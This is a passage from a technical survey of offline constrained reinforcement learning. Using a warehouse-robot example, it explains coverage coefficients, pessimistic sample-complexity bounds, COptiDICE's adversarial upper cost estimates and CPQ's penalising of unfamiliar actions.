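A simulator can try squeezing past a parked trolley a million times. The logs contain that action only as often as the operators chose it. The concentrability coefficient measures this limitation:

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d* is a state-action pair's share of the best policy's steps, weighted by the discount, and μ is the pair's share of the recorded steps. If squeezing past a trolley at a certain spot makes up 2% of the best policy's steps and 0.1% of the logs, C* is at least 20. C* is 1 if the logs match the best policy exactly, and infinite if they lack any state-action pair that the best policy visits.

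These ratios are much less extreme than importance-sampling weights for whole episodes, because they compare average visits instead of multiplying ratios across steps. If a new policy makes every recorded action 1% more probable, the ratio for a single state-action pair can stay near 1.01.

Early analyses required the data to cover every policy the algorithm might consider. With pessimism, coverage of the best policy is enough. Suppose the algorithm has an estimated reward R̂(π) for each policy and a bound e(π) on its error, which is large where data are scarce. It picks the policy π̂ with the highest value of R̂ − e. If π* is the best policy and R the true reward, then

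R(π̂) ≥ R̂(π̂) − e(π̂) ≥ R̂(π*) − e(π*) ≥ R(π*) − 2e(π*)

Only the error for the best policy remains, because any large error bound for a policy that relies on unrecorded situations also lowers that policy's score. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, credit Jin and colleagues with an efficient pessimistic algorithm whose data requirement grows as 1/ε². Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without constraints, any algorithm needs at least about SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) recorded steps in the worst case.

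A cost limit complicates the argument. If the algorithm accepts only policies whose high cost estimate is within the limit, every accepted policy is safe, but the best policy may not be among them. Suppose the limit is 25 contacts, the best policy's true cost is also 25, and the error bound is 3. The estimate may be 28, and adding the error bound gives a high estimate of 31. The algorithm then has to use a safer policy or mix one in, and the logs must cover that policy too. In the warehouse, the careful operators' logs provide this coverage. If the logs came only from the reckless operators, every policy's high estimate might exceed 25, and the algorithm would have no policy to accept even though safe ones exist.

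### Keeping the policy within the data

*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) combines a tightened limit with a direct restriction on policy shift, called deviation control. The algorithm considers only policies that visit each state-action pair at most ψ times as often as the logs do, where the user chooses ψ. With ψ = 10, an action that makes up 0.1% of the logs can make up at most 1% of the new policy's steps, and an action that never appears in the logs is ruled out. The cap also limits the weight of any single recorded step, so a few rare records cannot dominate the estimates.

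As a second restriction, Chen and colleagues cap the sum of all the ratios at (S + I)ψ. The cap is based on a result from linear programming: in a problem with S states and I constraints, some optimal policy uses at most S + I state-action pairs. With a single cost limit, that policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

The method assumes that some policy in the restricted class has room below the limit. It then lowers the cost target by a margin of 5(1 − γ)ζε. Because the theorem allows only values of ε up to 1/(10(1 − γ)), this margin never exceeds half the Slater constant. If ψ is at least C* and not much larger, the algorithm returns a policy with zero violation and a reward loss of order ε, with high probability, from about

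(S + I)C* / ((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²)

recorded steps, again without constants and logarithms. With one constraint and many states, this is about C*/(A(1 − γ)) times the strict bound for a simulator. For 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and C* = 20, that is a factor of 50. If the logs cover every state-action pair evenly and the best policy visits every state equally often, C* equals A and the factor falls to 1/(1 − γ).

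Chen and colleagues also proved that avoiding violations requires at least about (S + I)C*/((1 − γ)³ε²) steps in the worst case. They call their method optimal up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is true if one treats (1 − γ)ζ as a constant. Their lower bound doesn't contain ζ, but the simulator result implies that methods that use fixed data cannot avoid the 1/ζ² factor in general, since a simulator can always produce evenly spread logs.

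Additional limits on other costs add little to this bound. In a problem with 1,000 states, going from one limit to three replaces 1,001 with 1,003. By contrast, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to d limits, and its sample requirement grows with d under relaxed feasibility and with d³ under strict feasibility. Going from one limit to three would multiply the strict requirement by 27. That is an upper bound for one algorithm, and the much slower growth in the fixed-data result suggests a better analysis could reduce it.

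The main theorem also assumes that recorded steps are independent, but in real logs each step depends on the one before. For a single long recording, the requirement is multiplied by the square of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the robot's earlier position helps little in predicting its current one. If the mixing time is 50 steps, the requirement grows by a factor of 2,500.

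### When the coverage is unknown

Choosing ψ requires knowing C*, but C* depends on the best policy, which the algorithm is trying to find. Setting ψ too high only increases the amount of data needed, while setting it too low weakens the safety guarantee.

If ψ is below C*, the restricted class does not contain the best policy. The algorithm still earns nearly as much as the best safe policy in the class, provided the class contains a policy whose cost is below the limit by some margin. But Chen and colleagues can then prove only that the algorithm's cost exceeds the limit by at most the reward lost through the restriction. If the best safe policy earns 34 and the best one in the class earns 31, the guarantee allows an excess cost of up to 3, in the same units. The proof therefore does not rule out that overly cautious use of the data breaks the limit.

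Their remedy starts with a small ψ and doubles it. After each run, two checks on the data test whether a real policy could make the visits in the result and whether the policy is safe. If either check fails, ψ was too small. The procedure stops when consecutive runs pass and the reward has almost stopped rising. With high probability, the returned policy is safe and the final ψ is at most 4C*.

The returned policy may still fall short on reward. The best reward in the class rises with ψ up to C*, and each further increase in ψ adds no more than the one before. From this, Chen and colleagues derive that after moving from ψ to ψ′, the remaining loss is at most

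(C* − ψ) / (ψ′ − ψ) × the latest improvement

Suppose doubling ψ from 8 to 16 raises deliveries by only 0.1 parcels. The best policy could then deliver at most 0.15 more parcels if C* is 20, but it could deliver 9.9 more if C* is 800 because the fastest route hardly appears in the logs. A plateau in reward is therefore weak evidence that the data cover the best policy. The theorem guarantees a loss within ε only when ε is below a threshold that depends on the unknown problem.

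### Why zero violation needs room below the limit

All the strict results so far assume that ζ is positive. Chen and colleagues proved that fixed data cannot guarantee zero violation without this assumption. For any algorithm, there is a problem with one constraint and bounded C* in which the expected violation after n recorded steps is at least about

min{1/(1 − γ), √(SC*/((1 − γ)³n))}

Quadrupling the data halves this quantity, but no finite amount of data brings it to zero. Accepting less reward doesn't help either, because the theorem has no reward requirement.

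A building with only two routes shows why. One route makes 25 contacts and the other 25.5, but the algorithm can't be certain from the logs which is which. The limit is 25, so only the 25-contact route meets it, and any mixture of the two exceeds it. With finite logs, the algorithm sometimes picks the wrong route, so its expected violation is positive. A margin cannot help because it would lower the target below 25, which no policy can meet.

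The theorem applies to algorithms that must return a policy. A Seldonian algorithm can instead return no solution, which violates no constraint. A designer could also raise the limit slightly to create slack, but that is the same as relaxed feasibility.

### Large state spaces and partial coverage

Bounds that depend on the number of states are of little use for a robot with cameras, which may never see the same image twice. In *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) let the algorithm choose its critics and policies from given classes of functions, such as neural networks of a certain size. The data requirement then depends on the logarithm of the size of these classes instead of on the number of states. If the policy only has to satisfy the limit approximately, the requirement also scales as a coverage coefficient times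 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²).

That coefficient is the mean square, over the logs, of the ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the logs. It is often far below the largest ratio. If one pair makes up 2% of the policy's steps and 0.1% of the logs, and the policy visits the other pairs in proportion to the logs, the largest ratio is 20 but the mean square is only about 1.4. The new bound is also smaller than the one in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million at γ = 0.9. It does not need that paper's strong assumption that applying the Bellman backup to any function in the class gives another function in the class.

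Hong and colleagues satisfy the limit exactly by running the same algorithm with the cost target lowered by an amount of order ε. This does not change the order of their data requirement, because their requirement for approximate satisfaction already contains 1/ζ². The result is therefore consistent with the gap that Vaswani and colleagues found between relaxed and strict feasibility.

The drawback is that the data must cover every candidate policy, including bad ones that occur only during training. In each round, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost and sets λ to its maximum if the estimate is above the limit, or to zero if it is below. If the data cover that policy poorly, the estimate may fall on the wrong side of the limit, and the algorithm then sets λ to the wrong extreme. Hong and colleagues expect that weakening the coverage requirement would take pessimistic cost estimates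 and a different rule for λ.

The guarantee does not extend to their practical version, which uses neural networks. In tests on five simulated robot tasks, with cost limits of 10, 20 and 40, this version's average cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit on four tasks and just below it on the fifth.

Later results assume only that the data cover the best policy. Hong and Tewari achieved this for linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state-action pair. Their algorithm is computationally efficient, and the amount of data it needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for an earlier efficient method for unconstrained problems.

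Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, extended the idea to general classes of functions. Their algorithm optimises the policy while learning how strongly to weight each recorded step, so that the weighted logs represent the visits of a good policy. This avoids estimating the cost of each intermediate policy. The excess over the limit shrinks in proportion to C*/√n, so if C* doubles, reaching the same excess takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much in the bound of Chen and colleagues.

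The guarantee is also of a weaker kind, because it allows a small violation. To offset this, a designer could lower the target by the size of the violation, but would have to know C* to calculate that size, and the data would have to cover the best policy for the lower target.

Ko and colleagues found two ways in which methods of this type can fail even with good coverage. The first occurs in methods that, like COptiDICE, learn the weights and then train a policy to imitate the weighted logs. In their example with two states and two actions, the learned weights are good, yet imitation from a finite sample returns a worse policy with a probability that does not shrink as data accumulate. The second is that the game between the policy and the multipliers can have a stable solution that is not optimal, even if the function classes contain an optimal policy and all the optimal value functions.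 To rule this out, the theorem requires the class of critics to contain the correct value functions of every candidate policy.

In tests on eight simulated tasks, the algorithm was the only one of eight methods that kept its average cost below the limit on every task. Its average cost was 30% of the limit, although the theorem allows the cost to exceed the limit slightly. Its rewards were low, averaging 0.30 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values observed for a task. Imitating only the safe trajectories scored 0.52, with an average cost of 82% of the limit. On three of the eight tasks, the algorithm's reward was barely above zero or negative.

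### Which assumptions the logs can confirm

The Slater constant ζ is the easiest quantity in these theorems to check. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate it to within a factor of two if they have a simulator. With fixed logs, any recorded policy that is clearly safe gives a lower bound, which is enough. Suppose 400 logged episodes can be attributed to the careful operators and average 5 contacts. The Hoeffding margin is 6.1, so the operators' true average cost is at most 11.1 contacts with 95% confidence, and ζ is then at least 13.9 contacts.

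No such check exists for C*. Hong and Tewari, and Ko and colleagues, assume that the algorithm knows an upper bound on it. Suppose that no operator ever squeezed past a trolley. The logs would look the same whether squeezing past is quick and harmless or always ends in a collision. In the first case the best policy squeezes past and C* is infinite, while in the second it brakes and C* may be small. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge from outside the logs, such as the width of the aisle.

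The theorems assume that the class of critics contains the correct value functions. If no critic in the class fits held-out logs, the assumption has failed. A good fit doesn't confirm it, because the theorems require correct values for candidate policies, which may reach states or take actions that the logs rarely cover. A larger class of critics makes the assumption more plausible but requires more data. Ko and colleagues need the assumption to hold for every policy in the policy class.

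Every one of these results also assumes that there will be no deployment shift, which logs recorded beforehand cannot confirm.

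## Experiments that constrain an upper estimate of the cost

The theorems lower the cost target by an amount that depends on quantities, such as C*, that cannot be determined from the logs. Lee and colleagues' COptiDICE algorithm instead calculates an upper estimate of the policy's cost from the logs. A single setting, ε, controls the size of the resulting implicit margin.

### Optimising visit frequencies

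COptiDICE does without a cost critic. It searches directly for the best visit frequencies d(s, a), the share of its steps that a policy spends on each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected reward and cost are simple sums over these shares:

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − α · D(d, μ) subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)κ

As before, μ is each state-action pair's share of the logs, and (1 − γ)κ is the limit per step, 0.025 in the warehouse. D is a divergence, which is zero if d equals μ and grows as they differ, so α sets how strongly the algorithm keeps the policy near the data. The frequencies must also satisfy flow consistency, which means a policy can visit a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from other states. For example, a robot can't spend a tenth of its time at the loading bay without also taking the steps that lead there.

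Dividing d by μ gives a correction weight w for each pair. A weight of 3 means that the new policy takes that step three times as often as the logs do. If D is the average of ½(w − 1)² over the logs, the best weights have a simple formula:

w = max(0, 1 + advantage/α)

The advantage is r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s), averaged over the possible next states, where ν is a learned value for each state. With α = 0.1, a step with an advantage of 0.05 gets a weight of 1.5, and a step with an advantage of −0.1 or lower gets zero. A larger α moves all the weights closer to 1. The algorithm then trains a policy to imitate the logs, with each step counted in proportion to its weight w.

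The weights also give a cost estimate, the average of w · c over the logs. It uses only recorded actions, so it avoids the extrapolation that makes cost critics unreliable, but it still has sampling error. Lee and colleagues call the version that relies on this estimate naive COptiDICE and use it as a comparison.

### An adversary that reweights the logs

To get an upper estimate, Lee and colleagues imagine an adversary who can change how much each recorded step counts and wants the cost to look as high as possible. If p gives every recorded step the same share and q is the adversary's version, the adversary's problem is:

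maximise Σ q(x) u(x) subject to Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a recorded step and u(x) is its weighted cost w · c. The sum in the constraint is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p. When ε = 0, the adversary cannot change anything, so the result is the ordinary estimate.

The solution follows from putting a price τ on the divergence, just as λ puts a price on cost. The adversary then maximises Σ q(u − τ log(q/p)) + τε. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero, with the shares still adding up to 1, gives

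q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(u(x)/τ)

so costly steps gain share exponentially. Substituting this back leaves a minimisation over a single number:

upper estimate = min over τ of τ log Σ p(x) exp(u(x)/τ) + τε

Suppose the logs contain three equally common kinds of step, with weighted costs equivalent to 10, 20 and 30 contacts per 1,000 steps. The table shows what the adversary does at different values of ε.

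| ε | Shares of the three kinds | Upper estimate | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 20 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 26%, 33%, 42% | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.08 | 19%, 31%, 51% | 23.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.32 | 7%, 23%, 70% | 26.3 | 6.3 |

At ε = 0.32 the upper estimate exceeds the limit of 25, so λ rises and the policy has to become safer. For small ε, the margin is about √(2ε) times the standard deviation of the weighted costs. If the three costs were 19, 20 and 21, an ε of 0.08 would add only 0.3 contacts to the estimate. The margin is therefore larger when a few high-cost steps have large weights under the policy.

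The upper estimate cannot account for costs that are missing from the logs. If no recorded step that the policy uses has a contact, every u is zero, so the upper estimate is zero for any ε.

The full algorithm also requires the adversary to satisfy flow consistency. Otherwise, the adversary could count collisions more often without counting the approaches that lead to them more often. This requirement adds a second set of multipliers, one value χ(s) for each state, and replaces u with w(c + γχ(s′) − χ(s)) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀), where s₀ is a sampled starting state. The formulas otherwise stay the same.

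### From a confidence level to a tuning parameter

The adversary comes from *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which used it to compute confidence intervals for the value of one given policy. *CoinDICE* sets ε = ξ/n, where n is the number of recorded steps and ξ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (3.84 for 95%). If the steps are independent, the interval's coverage approaches 95% as n grows. The method doesn't require the operators' action probabilities or multiply ratios over an episode.

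This result applies to large samples. Dai and colleagues also proved a bound for finite samples, but even without its terms for the size of the function classes, 95% coverage requires a ξ of about 99, which makes the interval about five times as wide. Their experiments used the large-sample version. Across 200 datasets per setting, its coverage was closer to the intended level than that of importance sampling with a Bernstein bound, a t-test or the bootstrap, and its intervals were narrower. Coverage was worse on a simulated robot arm that required neural networks, probably because the optimisation stopped short of the optimum. On that task they measured coverage against the median estimate of many networks rather than the true value, so they could not detect an error common to all the networks.

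COptiDICE gives up the guarantee to save computation. CoinDICE recomputes the correction weights for the given policy each time it reweights the data. COptiDICE takes the weights from its policy optimisation and holds them fixed, so its worst-case search over reweightings doesn't account for errors in the correction weights. The policy also comes from the same logs as its cost estimate, which introduces the selection effect that a held-out test avoids. In the neural-network version, the algorithm computes the logarithm on batches of about 1,000 steps. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so this makes the upper estimate slightly too low.

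ε is then a setting to tune. In their experiments on small problems, Lee and colleagues used 0.1/N, where N is the number of trajectories, each up to 50 steps long. Under CoinDICE's formula this would be a confidence level of about 25% if each trajectory counted as one independent observation, and up to about 97% if each step did. Neither figure applies to COptiDICE, but the gap shows how little the value of ε says about the probability of a violation.

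### Random problems with known answers

Lee and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 10,000 randomly generated problems, small enough for them to calculate each policy's true cost. Each problem had 50 states, 4 actions and a cost limit of 0.1 per step. One action always had zero cost, so a safe policy existed, and the others had random costs, mostly close to 0 or 1. The only reward was in a hard-to-reach state.

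The behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09 in one set of tests and 0.11 in the other, and it earned most of the best policy's reward in both. The algorithms received between 10 and 2,000 trajectories. The comparison included the two versions of COptiDICE, plain imitation, a method that estimates a model of the problem and solves it exactly, and a version of SPIBB with a Lagrange multiplier for cost.

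| Method | Data with cost 0.09 | Data with cost 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Approaches the behaviour policy | Approaches the behaviour policy, so breaks the limit |
| Solving the estimated model | Severe violation and no reward gain with few trajectories | Severe violation |
| SPIBB with a multiplier | Higher reward, smaller violations | Severe violation |
| Naive COptiDICE | Higher reward, smaller violations | Severe violation |
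| COptiDICE | Much stricter compliance, more reward than SPIBB or the estimated model | Generally within the limit, less reward with very few trajectories |

The policy computed from the estimated model failed because it relied on state-action pairs with few records, where the model was most likely to be wrong. Staying near the data prevented much of this when the data were safe, but SPIBB and naive COptiDICE still sometimes exceeded the limit, even though the behaviour policy was below it. When the data were unsafe, staying near them pulled the policy towards a cost of 0.11. Since the two versions of COptiDICE otherwise treat the data the same way, the upper estimate accounts for the difference between their results.

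The pattern held when Lee and colleagues varied the limit from 0.08 to 0.12, and when they mixed trajectories from the safe and unsafe policies in proportions of 80 to 20 and 20 to 80. But these costs are averages over 10,000 problems, and an average below 0.1 is compatible with violations in many of them. It therefore does not assure a designer with a single problem that the limit will be met.

### Simulated robots

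The second set of tests used neural networks on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. A step had a cost of 1 if the robot broke a rule, such as a limit on joint speed or angle. The limit on average cost was 0.1 per step for the cart and the two-legged walker, and 0.3 for the other two. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 or 5,000 episodes per task from policies saved at different stages of online training, and mixed them so that a chosen share met the limit. Episodes with higher reward usually had higher cost.

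When 80% of the episodes in the data were safe, imitation generally stayed within the limit but earned little reward. Critic regularized regression (CRR), an established offline algorithm with no constraint, earned much more but gave no protection against violations. Adding a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier to CRR lowered its cost below imitation's on the three walking tasks, but its reward also fell clearly below imitation's. Naive COptiDICE frequently exceeded the limit. The full version exceeded it less than the others and earned significantly more reward than imitation. A larger ε gave lower costs, as expected from the derivation.

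Lee and colleagues also tested the two-legged walker with data in which 50% and 20% of episodes were safe. Reward and cost rose for every algorithm as the share of unsafe episodes grew. Naive COptiDICE severely violated the cost limit when most episodes were unsafe, whereas the full version was more robust across all three mixtures.

These averages cover only five runs per task. Lee and colleagues also chose α separately for each task from three values, whereas a designer with only logs would have to choose both α and ε without trial runs. The advantage did not carry over to later benchmarks, where COptiDICE exceeded the limit on most tasks. In *Certified Safety Curation*, it stayed within the limit on 2 of 15 tasks.

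### When staying near the data is enough

A result from the following year seems to contradict the finding that staying close to the data does not ensure that a policy meets the cost limit. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with ordinary offline algorithms that had no cost limit. For many of these policies, they deliberately made the reward wrong by setting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers, or reversing its sign. On several datasets the resulting policies still performed well. A simulated hopping robot moved forward and stayed upright longer than it had under the policy that collected the data, although the wrong rewards favoured neither behaviour.

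The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were also constrained to stay within the data. In the hopper's logs, episodes end when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues removed those final steps when they trained on wrong rewards. Falling therefore takes the robot outside the data, so it can stay inside only by continuing to hop, whatever the reward.

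This requires planning ahead. Imitation copies actions that are each in the data, but a sequence of them may still end in a fall.

The effect depends on what is missing from the data. It was weaker on logs from many different policies, which contain both good and bad ways of staying upright. Data from a running robot whose episodes all lasted 1,000 steps had no such bias, and algorithms trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. So more diverse data can make a pessimistic algorithm less safe if the reward is poor.

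Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will, with high probability, visit only safe states if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. Lee and colleagues' data do not meet the first condition, because even the policy with a cost of 0.09 took costly actions. Another policy could take those actions more often without leaving that policy's recorded data. The survival instinct limits which actions a policy takes but not how often it takes them, so it may not keep the policy within a cost limit.

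Lee and colleagues also ran a test in which the behaviour policy took only the zero-cost action. A policy that stays within those data incurs no cost, as Li and colleagues would predict, but it cannot improve on the behaviour policy because the data contain only one action for each state.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, put a number on how much safety closeness provides. They bound a policy's discounted cost by

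cost of the behaviour policy + (c_max + γη) · √(2ρ) / (1 − γ)²

where c_max is the largest cost of one step, ρ limits the KL divergence between the two policies in every state, and η depends on how the behaviour policy's actions compare in cost with the new policy's. The careful operators' 5 contacts per episode correspond to a discounted cost of 0.5, which leaves room for 2 more under the limit of 2.5. With γ = 0.99, and even if η is zero, ρ can be at most 0.00000002, so the new policy can hardly change anything. For the mixture of careful and reckless operators, the first term is already 3.5, and no degree of closeness is enough.

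Li and colleagues created safe data by deleting the costly steps from an offline safety benchmark, then ran two pessimistic algorithms on it without any cost limit. The results were comparable to those of the best specialised method for each task, and costs were generally low, except on tasks where the robot has to move in circles, which other methods also struggled with. They describe these results as preliminary.

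In the warehouse, deleting every contact would amount to a safety margin of 25, the whole limit. Since even the safest policy makes 5 contacts per episode, no policy could stay within the remaining data, and the second condition would fail. Deletion can also hide risk. If squeezing past a trolley ends in a collision 3 times in 10, deleting the collisions leaves only the successes, so the action looks both familiar and safe. This matters less in an environment with little randomness, because the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result.

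### Errors in the correction weights

COptiDICE's adversary depends on the correction weights being right, but later research found a common source of error in them. Several newer algorithms in this family earn more reward because they change how training updates ν. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this change makes the weights violate flow consistency. The weights then correct how often the policy takes each action in a state, but not how often it reaches the state.

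Suppose the operators spent 10% of their steps in a crowded aisle and touched something once every 10 steps while there, which gives 10 contacts per 1,000 steps. The new policy drives as they did but turns into that aisle more often, so it spends 40% of its steps there. Its true cost is 40 contacts per 1,000 steps. The action weights differ from 1 only at the junction, so the estimate remains about 10. For the adversary to raise it to 40, ε would have to be at least 0.026, about 100 times the value that Lee and colleagues would use for 400 trajectories.

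Kim and colleagues fix this by solving for the missing state weights in a second step. On three simulated robots, this reduced the typical error in estimated reward from 88–112 to 9–26. Their algorithm then kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks of their main comparison, although it uses the plain cost estimate rather than an upper bound. On a few tasks the average was 98% or 99% of the limit, which leaves almost no room for the cost to rise if the environment changes.

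### Ensembles, tails and calibration

Most recent methods still use cost critics and build the upper estimate from several of them. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four critics' predictions when it screens actions. If the four errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest prediction is too low only 1 time in 16. But critics that learn from the same logs share errors. If the logs contain no example of an operator squeezing past a trolley, all four critics may predict 2 contacts when the true number is 12, and their agreement makes the prediction look reliable. The paper accordingly calls the maximum a heuristic.

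Distributional critics predict the distribution of future costs instead of only the average. A designer can then limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) combines this with an ensemble by computing an upper bound for each quantile of cost and averaging the highest bounds. Unlike offline algorithms, its algorithm collects new data as it learns, and that data can reveal its mistakes.

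A constraint on the tail of the cost distribution still needs a margin, because the tail estimate can be wrong. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that if a critic's predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the estimated average of the worst share q of outcomes can be wrong by up to δ/√q. An error of 2 contacts can become 6.3 for the worst tenth of episodes and 20 for the worst hundredth. Calculating δ requires the true cost distribution, which nobody has. The paper does not tighten the cost limit to allow for this error, because the error stayed small in its experiments, which were not specifically offline.

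Conformal methods are designed to measure the error instead of assuming it. Split conformal calibration compares predictions with outcomes in held-out data and widens the prediction intervals until they cover a chosen share of those outcomes. *UNIQ* (2026) uses this to scale the disagreement among an ensemble's critics, so its conservatism varies from state to state. It calibrates reward values, and a version for cost would need the upper end of the interval. The usual guarantee also requires that the calibration data resemble the cases in use. The operators' logs don't meet this requirement for a policy that acts differently, so policy shift affects the calibration as well as the critic.

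An upper estimate can also be used more simply, as a final check that a policy must pass before deployment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using a confidence interval from off-policy evaluation for this check, and notes that evaluating one policy requires only data that cover that policy. Chemingui and colleagues instead design their training procedure to avoid off-policy evaluation.

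*Certified Safety Curation* calibrates the training data instead of the cost estimate. It ranks trajectories by a learned safety score, imitates those with the highest scores, and uses 200 labelled trajectories to test what share of the selection exceeds the cost limit. If the strictest selection contains 30 of the labelled trajectories, no more than 4 of them may be unsafe for the method to certify with 90% confidence that at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe. If the test succeeds, the method tries larger selections one at a time and stops at the first failure, which keeps the overall error rate at 10% without a correction for multiple tests. It issued a certificate on only four of 15 benchmark tasks, although its policies stayed within the limit on 12.

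The certificate does not directly bound the policy's cost. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the fallback selection was unsafe, below the permitted 25%, but the policy trained on it had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. A policy that imitated only trajectories within the limit still had a cost of 37. *Certified Safety Curation* therefore also computes an empirical Bernstein bound on the finished policy's cost, which confirmed that the cost was within the limit in every training run on 10 of the 15 tasks. Computing this bound requires test episodes with the new policy, so the policy has to be run before anyone knows whether it is safe.

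## Experiments that count unfamiliar actions as unsafe

An adversary that reweights the logs can give recorded contacts more weight but cannot add new ones. Xu and colleagues' Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) instead handles missing records by assuming that any action unlike those in the data has a cost above the limit.

### Why staying close to the data is not enough

Xu and colleagues designed CPQ for mixed data, such as logs from both careful and reckless operators, where a policy that stays close to the data can exceed the cost limit. Methods that keep the policy close to the data typically add a constraint D(π, β) ≤ ξ, which caps the divergence between the new policy π and the behaviour policy β.

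Whether this constraint conflicts with the cost limit depends on ξ. Suppose a share p of the records in some state comes from the careful operators. A policy that copies only them has a KL divergence from the mixture of at most ln(1/p) in that state. This bound is 0.69 if half the records are theirs and 4.6 if one in 100 is. Setting ξ to 4.6 would allow the careful policy, but it would also let the robot always take any action that operators took once in 100 visits, however dangerous, because the divergence depends on how common an action is, not on its cost.

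The conflict also disrupts training. When Xu and colleagues gave an established offline algorithm a separate Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, the two multipliers rose alternately and the reward lost most of its influence. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still takes this conflict as its starting point.

CPQ drops the constraint on divergence. It allows an action that resembles recorded ones and has an estimated cost within the limit, even if the operators usually chose a different one.

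### How CPQ detects and penalises unfamiliar actions

CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks, on the logs. The encoder turns a state and an action into a code, in the form of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a code drawn from that distribution. Training favours accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that differ from the standard normal distribution. For each component of the code, the KL divergence from the standard normal is

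½(m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

CPQ treats an action as out-of-distribution if the total reaches a threshold. With one component and σ = 0.8, an action with a mean of 0.5 scores 0.17 and an action with a mean of 3 scores 4.5, so a threshold of 1 would separate them. CPQ can miss unfamiliar actions, because the encoder trains only on recorded actions and this doesn't ensure that unfamiliar ones get an unusual code. It can also treat a familiar action as out-of-distribution if the encoder encodes it very precisely. For example, an action with a mean of 0 and σ = 0.1 scores 1.8, which is above the threshold of 1.

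During training, CPQ samples several actions from the current policy and raises the estimated cost of those that fail the test. The cost critic minimises

(squared Bellman error) − α · (average estimated cost of the unfamiliar actions)

The weight α grows until that average reaches 1.5 times the limit. The warehouse's discounted limit is 2.5, so the target is 3.75. Because the target applies to an average, the estimates for some unfamiliar actions can stay below the limit. For example, estimates of 5.5 and 2 average 3.75, but the action with the estimate of 2 still passes.

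The reward critic then ignores any future that begins with an action over the limit:

Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ] · Q_r(s′, a′)

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the parked trolley example, the critic estimates the future cost of squeezing past at 2, but the true cost is 12. Suppose the estimated future reward is 10 for squeezing past and 8 for braking, and the previous step has a reward of 0.1. If the policy squeezes past, an ordinary backup values the previous step at 0.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10. CPQ raises the estimated cost to 3.75, so the condition fails, the bracket becomes 0, and the value falls to 0.1. If the policy brakes, the estimated cost is 1, so the condition holds and the value is 0.1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.02. The policy update uses the same bracket, so the robot learns to brake.

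Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards cannot be negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If the robot loses a point for every step until delivery, braking might be worth −8, and squeezing past would rank higher because it is worth zero. The test also cannot rank actions in a state where all of them exceed the limit, because each is then worth zero. If a robot is already sliding towards a shelf, the test therefore cannot identify the gentlest collision.

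The inflated costs also spread to familiar actions, because the cost backup has no such bracket. As long as the policy would squeeze past at an estimated cost of 3.75, the step before gets an estimate of 3.71, and the estimates stay above 2.5 for 40 steps back. A well-recorded corridor can therefore look unsafe until the policy changes. Xu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic distorted this way did not work well with a Lagrange multiplier, so CPQ uses it only for the yes-or-no test.

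### What the theorems establish

The first theorem deals with critics stored as a table, with exact transition probabilities. The inflated estimate is then

Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2) · (I − γP)⁻¹(ν/β)

Here ν is the probability that CPQ proposes an action as unfamiliar, β is the action's probability in the data, I is the identity matrix and P holds the transition probabilities under the policy. The theorem states that a large enough α raises the estimated cost of every out-of-distribution action to the limit or above. It defines an action as out-of-distribution if β/ν is at most a small number ε.

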